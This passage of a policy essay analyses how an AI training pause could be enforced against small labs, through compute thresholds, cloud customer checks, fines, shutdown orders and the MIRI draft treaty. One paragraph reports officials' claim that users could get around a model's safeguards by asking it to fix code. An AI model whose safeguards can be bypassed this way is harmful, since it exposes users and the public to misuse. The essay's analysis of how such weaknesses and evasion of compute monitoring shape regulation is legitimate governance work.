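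One part of the order did cover small developers. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as protein sequences, the threshold was only 10^23 operations, which 1,000 H100s can perform in 28 hours. EvolutionaryScale, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, used about ten times that to train its protein model ESM3, which it released in 2024. Someone who trains such a model may work in a biology department and not follow AI legislation, so publicity would have mattered more here than for the 10^26 threshold.

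New York's RAISE Act revives registration at state level, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The act is not yet in force, so its register is untested. Only large frontier developers have to register, and a company with enough revenue to meet the act's threshold already has customers and accounts. The register may give officials a contact person and better information about each company, but they are unlikely to discover unknown developers through it.

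### Who would have heard before publication

Two example companies from earlier sections, neither of which has published anything, show how much the trigger matters. One trains on 1,000 H100s for 120 days. The other, which has raised $3 billion but has no revenue, trains on 10,000 H100s for the same time.

| Regime | What triggers the duty | 1,000 H100s, 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 H100s, 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, no revenue |
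|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | training above 10^25 FLOP, for a model meant for the EU market | notice due, normally before the threshold | the same |
| China's filing system | offering a service to the public | nothing until it prepares a launch | the same |
| New York RAISE Act | training above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | nothing | nothing |
| US executive order, 2023 to 2025 | actual or planned training above 10^26 FLOP | nothing | report due, including on planned runs |

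Only the EU's rule and the former American one would have required a notice because of the training itself. China's filing also comes before release, but only labs preparing a public launch must make it. If the richer company planned no launch in Europe or China, only the American rule would have applied, and that rule no longer exists. The EU and American rules also depend on developers being honest, since neither gave the authority any way to detect an unreported training run.

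The real small labs described earlier trained models below both thresholds. A lower threshold would cover such labs, but the pause would then also have to reach many more developers who are not used to dealing with regulators.

### What happened when small firms had to register

Financial regulators have longer experience with registering small firms. Since the end of 2001, American businesses that transfer money, cash cheques or exchange currency, many of them corner shops, have had to register with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. A study from the 1990s estimated that there were roughly 200,000 such businesses, but a few years after the deadline only some 20,000 to 25,000 had registered.

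A shop that only acts as an agent for a larger company, such as Western Union, does not have to register. It was unclear how many of the roughly 175,000 shops missing from the register were exempt agents and how many were breaking the law, so these figures do not show what share of the shops required to register failed to do so. A register of AI developers would have the same problem if it exempted most small labs, because the authority would not know how many developers should be on it.

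In 2005 FinCEN and the bank regulators said that banks should confirm that any money-transfer business with an account has registered, and file a report if it has not. The owner may never have read the registration rule, but can't easily run the business without a bank account. Most small AI labs similarly depend on a supplier, because they rent their chips.

### How a cloud company would check its customers

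A know-your-customer rule for computing power could work in four steps:

1. The cloud company checks the customer's identity before renting out chips. If the customer is a company, it also checks who owns it.
2. It adds up how much computing power the customer has booked or used, and compares the total with a threshold.
3. If the total is above the threshold, it reports the customer to the authority.
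4. It refuses customers who fail the identity check, and stops serving those whose training the authority has forbidden.

Cloud companies already have much of the information they would need to report a developer. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses among the things these companies record. The companies also know how many chips a customer has reserved and for how long, how much data moves between the servers and how much electricity the job uses. They do not normally look at a customer's code or data.

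The cloud company can calculate the most training compute a customer could use from the number of chips and the length of the booking, with the formula from the first section. But the customer may not be training anything. A bank that runs a finished model for its staff around the clock could book as many chips as a lab that is building a new one. Seferis and Fist therefore propose that cloud companies first use technical measurements to sort jobs into training, running a finished model, and work unrelated to AI.

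A low threshold would make this sorting a lot of work. At the rental price assumed earlier, about $700,000 buys enough H100 time for 10^24 FLOP, and many ordinary businesses probably spend that much on AI. The cloud company could ask customers near the threshold to declare what they are doing, and honest labs would also learn from this that a rule exists.

The reporting deadline matters as well. Suppose a cloud company had to report within 15 days of a customer using 10^24 FLOP. A lab with 1,000 H100s would reach that amount on day 12, and the report would arrive by day 27, almost three months before the lab reached 10^25 FLOP. A lab with 10,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP after 28 hours and 10^25 FLOP on day 12, so the authority might not hear of the run until after it had broken the limit. Requiring the report at booking would be better, because the customer has to state the number of chips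 and the rental period then anyway, and the authority could learn of the run before it started.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare suppliers' checks on customers to income tax that an employer withholds from wages. The main advantage over a register is that a lab that never registers would still have to pass its supplier's checks, just as an employee who never files a tax return has still paid most of the tax. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also apply the checks to people who buy chips, and verify afterwards where the chips are.

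### The proposal of January 2024

The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind on 29 January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would have had 15 days to report a transaction that could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The department could then have restricted or prohibited the customer's access. It left the technical definition of a large model for later.

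The department took comments until the end of April 2024 but did not issue a final rule before the change of president. Trump then revoked the 2023 order, which had called for the AI reports. An order from January 2021 still provides a basis for identity checks on foreign customers, but the proposal appears to have gone no further.

Even if it had taken effect, the rule would have done little to enforce a pause within the United States. It covered foreign hackers and foreign AI developers, so a cloud company would not have had to report a startup in Texas, however much AI training the startup did. A pause law would need to cover domestic customers too, and would probably meet more opposition because it would put American businesses under surveillance by their own suppliers.

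The proposal dealt sensibly with middlemen. Small labs often rent computing power through them, as Arcee did when Prime Intellect supplied the cluster for Trinity Large. The data centre's owner may know only the middleman, who knows the lab. If the rule binds only the largest cloud companies, they may report the middleman's name and leave the authority to find out who the real customer is.

### When one supplier sees only part of a run

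A developer may use several cloud companies, often for ordinary reasons such as a chip shortage, a better price elsewhere, or a contract that ends before the training does. Each supplier then sees only its own share of the work, which may be below the reporting threshold even though the whole run is far above it. Some developers could also divide their work deliberately to avoid being reported, as people split cash deposits to avoid the reports that banks must file on large ones.

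The reports therefore have to go to one place so that somebody can add them up. Seferis and Fist propose that cloud companies share records of large jobs with each other or with a central regulator, using customer identifiers instead of legal names to protect privacy. The threshold for a supplier's report must also be well below the legal limit on training, or the parts of a divided training run would never appear in the records. Identity checks matter most here, because the regulator can combine the records of two accounts only if it knows they belong to the same customer.

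Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting divided runs is probably feasible, but some of their assumptions suit large developers better than small ones. They expect fewer than ten cloud companies worldwide to be capable of frontier training, so only a few would have to share records. A lab that needs 1,000 chips has many more suppliers to choose from, including small companies with no compliance department. The conclusion also rests on an analysis of scenarios rather than a trial with real customers. Finally, they aim to make secret frontier training take three years or more, rather than to prevent it. They argue that the best models should be well ahead of the secretly trained model by then, but under a pause the best models would not be advancing.

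A cloud company in a state outside the pause would have no duty to report its customers, and a lab could rent from it over the internet without moving any employees. Members of the pause could forbid their own companies to rent there, but would have trouble checking, because the foreign supplier would hold the records. They would have more influence over the supplier if it still needed new chips from companies in member states. Those companies could make identity checks and reports a condition of sale, although a supplier with enough older chips could refuse and keep serving small labs for years.

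## What authorities can do to a small lab once they know of it

When a cloud company or a former employee reports a lab that is training above the limit, a letter from an official may be enough to make it stop if nobody there had heard of the rule. If the lab intends to continue, the official needs legal powers, and few existing powers suit a small developer.

### Powers in force and powers proposed

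Several of the American powers in the table come from export control and sanctions law, which Congress did not write with training limits in mind.

| Power | In force in December 2026 | Not yet in force, or only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | EU: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California: up to $1 million per violation | New York, from January 2027: up to $1 million, then $3 million |
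| Order to stop training | EU: can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk. United States: nothing specific to AI | FRONTIER Act, Amodei's outline, MIRI's draft treaty |
| Blocking a model from a market | EU; China, for public services; United States, through export controls | Anthropic's June framework |
| Cutting off cloud service | United States, for customers under financial sanctions | know-your-customer rules |
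| Seizing chips | United States, for chips exported illegally | MIRI's draft treaty |
| Prison for individuals | United States: up to 20 years for wilful export offences | MIRI's draft treaty, which leaves the penalties to each state |

The EU's fine is the most likely to hurt a small lab. The European Commission could fine a company with no turnover up to €15 million, because the cap is either that sum or a share of turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict the sale of a model or have it withdrawn. But these powers are aimed at models on the EU market, so a lab that doesn't release its model may never face them.

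California's fine applies only to large frontier developers, so the company with $3 billion and no revenue could ignore its reporting duties without risking the fine. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), only the state's Attorney General can sue for the fine. A safety employee who suffers retaliation could still take the company to court and ask a judge to stop the retaliation and award legal fees. The legislature wrote into the act that smaller companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

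The New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) limits the state's fines to large frontier developers in the same way. It also rules out private lawsuits over violations.

The Secretary of Commerce could not use the FRONTIER Act's emergency power against our company with 1,000 H100s, because it stops training at about a tenth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let officials raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. If dangerous models came to need less compute, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

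According to Hot Air's summary, Amodei's November outline would let the government use a defined administrative process to stop the companies it covers from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. The White House accord has no comparable provision, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

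### How much a fine deters

A simple way to estimate the deterrent effect of a fine is to multiply it by the chance of having to pay it:

expected penalty = chance of being caught × fine

With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million and an even chance of detection, the expected penalty is $500,000. That is less than 0.2% of a $300 million funding round. The company that spends $800 million a year on AI research spends that much in under six hours, and it would not be fined under SB 53.

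Both states started with higher maximum fines. New York's were $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for any later one, before the state cut both to a tenth, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California also cut its maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. With a $10 million maximum, the expected penalty would have been $5 million, slightly less than the cost of renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP. That might have deterred a lab with modest funding, but hardly one with billions.

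Suppose an illegal run would add $100 million to a company's value. If the company keeps this gain even when it is caught, and the chance of detection is 50%, the fine must exceed $200 million to deter the run. If the authority can also eliminate the gain by blocking the model, a fine above $100 million is enough. With only a 10% chance of detection, those thresholds rise to $1 billion and $900 million. Blocking the model therefore reduces the necessary fine by a smaller proportion when detection is less likely.

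Most small labs could not pay fines of this size. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the sum needs a correction:

expected penalty = chance of being caught × the smaller of the fine and the company's assets

The ten-person lab owns chips worth about $2 million, and a fine cannot collect more than the lab has. If the lab has a 50% chance of being caught, its expected penalty is at most about $1 million, whether the law sets the fine at $2 million or $200 million. If it instead rented its chips and had spent its investors' money, it might pay nothing.

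Cutting off the chips works better, because it doesn't depend on the lab's bank balance. Our company with 1,000 rented H100s pays its supplier about $60,000 a day, and the supplier could end the service within hours. But developers save copies of a model as they train it, so the lab could take the latest copy to another cloud company and continue training. An order to stop therefore has to cover every supplier, and the authority has to secure the saved copies too. The MIRI draft would not let its international inspectors remove data or storage devices from a training site, so national police would have to do this.

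A ban on sales matters most to a lab that needs customers soon. A lab funded by investors can wait, although its investors may not want to fund a model that nobody is allowed to buy.

Personal liability lets authorities penalize founders whose company has no assets. Scher and colleagues think penalties for banned research may have to be severe, and cite the fines and prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In a footnote, they suggest that states might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Penalties this severe would be absurd for a team that miscounted its compute and went 4% over the limit. Criminal liability should depend on intent, partly because people who fear prison for an honest mistake are less likely to report it.

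Fines work mainly against companies with money to lose. The sanctions that still work on a poor lab are the loss of its chips or cloud service and, for deliberate offenders, the threat of prison.

### When the run ends before the investigation

Even a strong sanction may come too late. A lab with 10,000 H100s reaches 10^25 FLOP in 12 days. The European Commission, by contrast, sent questions in August and was still reviewing the answers in October. A lawsuit over a fine would usually take even longer.

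Governments can move faster. According to thezvi's *AI #173*, the order that made Anthropic switch off its strongest models in June 2026 arrived at 5:23 pm on a Friday. Officials said that users could get around the safeguards of one of them, Claude Fable 5. thezvi considers the order a mistake. The supposed trick was to ask the model to fix some code, and two other models easily found the same weaknesses. Anthropic staff met officials in Washington on the Monday, but the models were still off a week after the order.

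A ten-person lab would have more trouble getting such a meeting. If it rented its 64 chips and had to keep paying for them, a mistaken month-long order would cost it about $115,000, on top of the lost work. Officials who can act within hours should therefore have to justify an order within days, and a small lab needs a quick and cheap way to appeal.

The June order worked because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. If a lab has published its model's trained parameters, no order can undo the release. A court can make a website delete the files, but anyone who has already downloaded them can keep using and copying them, so the EU's power to have a model withdrawn is of limited use. A later fine might deter other labs, but it would not remove the copies already in circulation.

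The best argument for requiring approval before training is that some damage would be hard to repair afterwards. The News International reports a similar dispute over the accord. Sacks says security laws would punish companies for neglecting risks, and safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage. For most products, compensation and a recall can repair at least part of the damage. The damage from a published model that helps people make biological weapons would be much harder to repair.

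Requiring a permit also makes the official's case simpler. To suspend a run under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a present or impending risk that a model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That is hard to show for a half-trained model that nobody outside the lab has tested. Under a permit system, the official would need to show only that the run was large enough to require a permit and that the lab had none. A cloud company could make the same check before renting out the chips.

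Amodei's outline has some of these features. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) adds a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. That would give an evaluator time to object, though small labs would not be covered.

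Prior approval makes honest labs wait as well. Most of them are harmless, and a lab that has already booked 1,000 H100s loses $60,000 for each day it waits. Automatic approval after a deadline would protect such labs, provided the office had enough staff to look at the dangerous cases first.

Authorities would also take time to approve the smallest clusters. Scher and colleagues expect them to register clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day of the treaty, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest could take up to two years, although the draft treaty sets a deadline of 120 days for all of them. The ten-person lab's 64 chips could complete a banned run of 10^24 FLOP in about six months, so an uncooperative lab of that size might finish one before authorities collected its servers.

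### Moving away or starting again

A lab that receives an order to stop can move to another country, or its staff can resign and found a new company.

A lab can't always escape a law by moving, because some laws apply wherever its product is available. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the RAISE Act applies to developers who make their models available in New York. It would cover a lab in Dubai with customers in Manhattan, but apparently not a Manhattan lab that offered its model to nobody in the state. That scope is sensible for a law about products, but a pause would also have to cover training inside the country, whoever the customers were.

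People often try to evade enforcement by starting a new company, and American courts can partly prevent this. An injunction against a company also binds its officers and employees, and anyone who knows of the order and works with them to evade it. A founder who reopened under another name would probably be in contempt of court. Engineers who left for their own reasons and started a lab a year later would not be, even if they used what they had learned. A new company also has no record of violations, so if New York's fines applied to small labs, the maximum for its first violation would be $1 million, instead of the $3 million for later violations.

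The MIRI draft applies its research restrictions to people. Member states would forbid them to fund, host, supervise, teach, publish or otherwise help with banned research. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three states would have to stop its part of the work.

In a forum post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that even a few researchers could greatly help a project outside the agreement. It wants researchers to know that they risk arrest for banned work even if they have moved to a country that allows it. A state that hosts such a project is unlikely to extradite them, so the threat would mainly deter people who want to go home or travel. Arresting them would also mean punishing work that was legal where they did it, which many democracies would accept only for very serious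 offences.

### When the host state has not joined

The same post answers a broader objection, that a pause fails unless every country joins:

- Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips.
- A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly all production of such chips, along with the machines and memory it requires.
- Countries outside the coalition could not buy new chips or rent unmonitored ones inside it, and their old chips would gradually wear out.
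- Without enough chips, they could not train frontier models in a reasonable time.
- Therefore, the coalition can prevent frontier training everywhere without universal membership.

The second step is plausible as long as China takes part. According to the post, it is vital that the countries with many advanced chips join. Without China, the coalition would face a large rival building its own supply chain. Better algorithms developed elsewhere might one day cancel the coalition's advantage in computing power, according to the post, but this would probably take a state with few chips many years.

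The argument is weaker for small labs, which need few chips. Suppose a lab outside the coalition owns 1,000 H100s and a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year. After five years it has about 590 left, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP in roughly 200 days. An export ban could keep this lab from growing to the scale of today's leading labs, but it would take a very long time to bring the lab below the limits in MIRI's draft.

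The coalition would also give countries reasons to join. Members could use its computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer states would help poorer ones with the cost of monitoring. Non-members would lose access to chips and face import bans on their AI services. These incentives matter for closing small labs because the host country's police are best placed to do it. A government that hosts a single ten-person lab gains little from protecting it, and might close it in return for access to chips.

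Sanctions might not stop a government that wants superintelligence for itself. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, though the post offers the country as an example of how the world can deal with a state that seeks dangerous technology. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable its large clusters, but a state determined to build superintelligence would have an obvious reason to refuse.

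### Disrupting a project abroad

If persuasion fails, the draft permits "protective actions". Trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council would normally come first. A member could then sabotage the project through a cyberattack, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. The member would need credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence in breach of the rules, and its response would have to be necessary and proportionate. It would also have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop. The draft forbids annexation and regime change.

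Scher and colleagues name several precedents for sabotage and military strikes. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors.

These cases show that powerful states sometimes do such things, but not that the law allows it. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers extend the right to an attack that is about to happen, but a training run that might produce a dangerous system months later is well outside even that reading. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor. The Council could authorise force itself, but any of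 its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

Members would promise not to retaliate against a proper protective action, but a state outside the agreement would not be bound by that promise and could treat an air strike as an act of war. If that state had nuclear weapons, or an ally that did, the strike could itself cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues reply that stating the threat openly makes it more credible, so a strike is less likely to be needed. Deterrence can work that way, but only if the other side believes that members would risk a war over a training run.

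The safeguards against misuse by the United States or China are weak. The Executive Council reviews each action after it has begun, and those two countries are its only members at first. The council decides by consensus, so a finding against either country would presumably need that country's own vote.

The draft presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits is trying to build superintelligence, so its rules, applied literally, would also cover very small projects. About $70,000 of chip rental is enough to break the post-training limit. The proportionality requirement should rule out an air strike on a few servers in an office building, and a cyberattack would also be hard to justify. For a small lab abroad, the realistic options are pressure on the host government, an end to chip sales and cloud access, and perhaps an offer of money.

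### Paying labs to comply

Scher and colleagues propose paying owners who bring in their chips. A government could buy the chips, or let the owner keep them in a monitored data centre, perhaps with subsidised electricity. It could also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them for secret use. They rate such schemes as very useful for finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100s inside a country, and expect satellites to be no help in finding clusters of that size.

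The US government may be legally required to make some payment. The Fifth Amendment lets it take private property for public use only if it pays just compensation, and Scher and colleagues think the chip rules might rely on this power.

Buying out the ten-person lab would cost about $2 million, and buying out 1,000 labs like it about $2 billion. The offers would have to compete with black-market prices for unregistered chips, which a ban could raise. Buyouts would still cost much less than searching thousands of ordinary buildings, and most owners would probably prefer a legal sale to a risky one.

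After a lab loses its chips, its staff still know how to train models. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests funding jobs in safer research for former AI developers, much like the scheme that kept Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. This would help the researchers and make them more expensive for a hostile state to hire. At an assumed $300,000 a year each, jobs for the ten-person lab would cost $3 million a year, more than its chips are worth. The best-paid AI researchers earn far more than $300,000, so the scheme would suit ordinary engineers better than the few people a hostile state would most like to recruit.

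Payments could also attract people who never meant to train a large model. If the government announced its price in advance, traders might buy chips just to resell them at that price, and new labs might open to qualify for the jobs. Limiting the offer to chips bought and staff hired before the announcement would prevent most of this.
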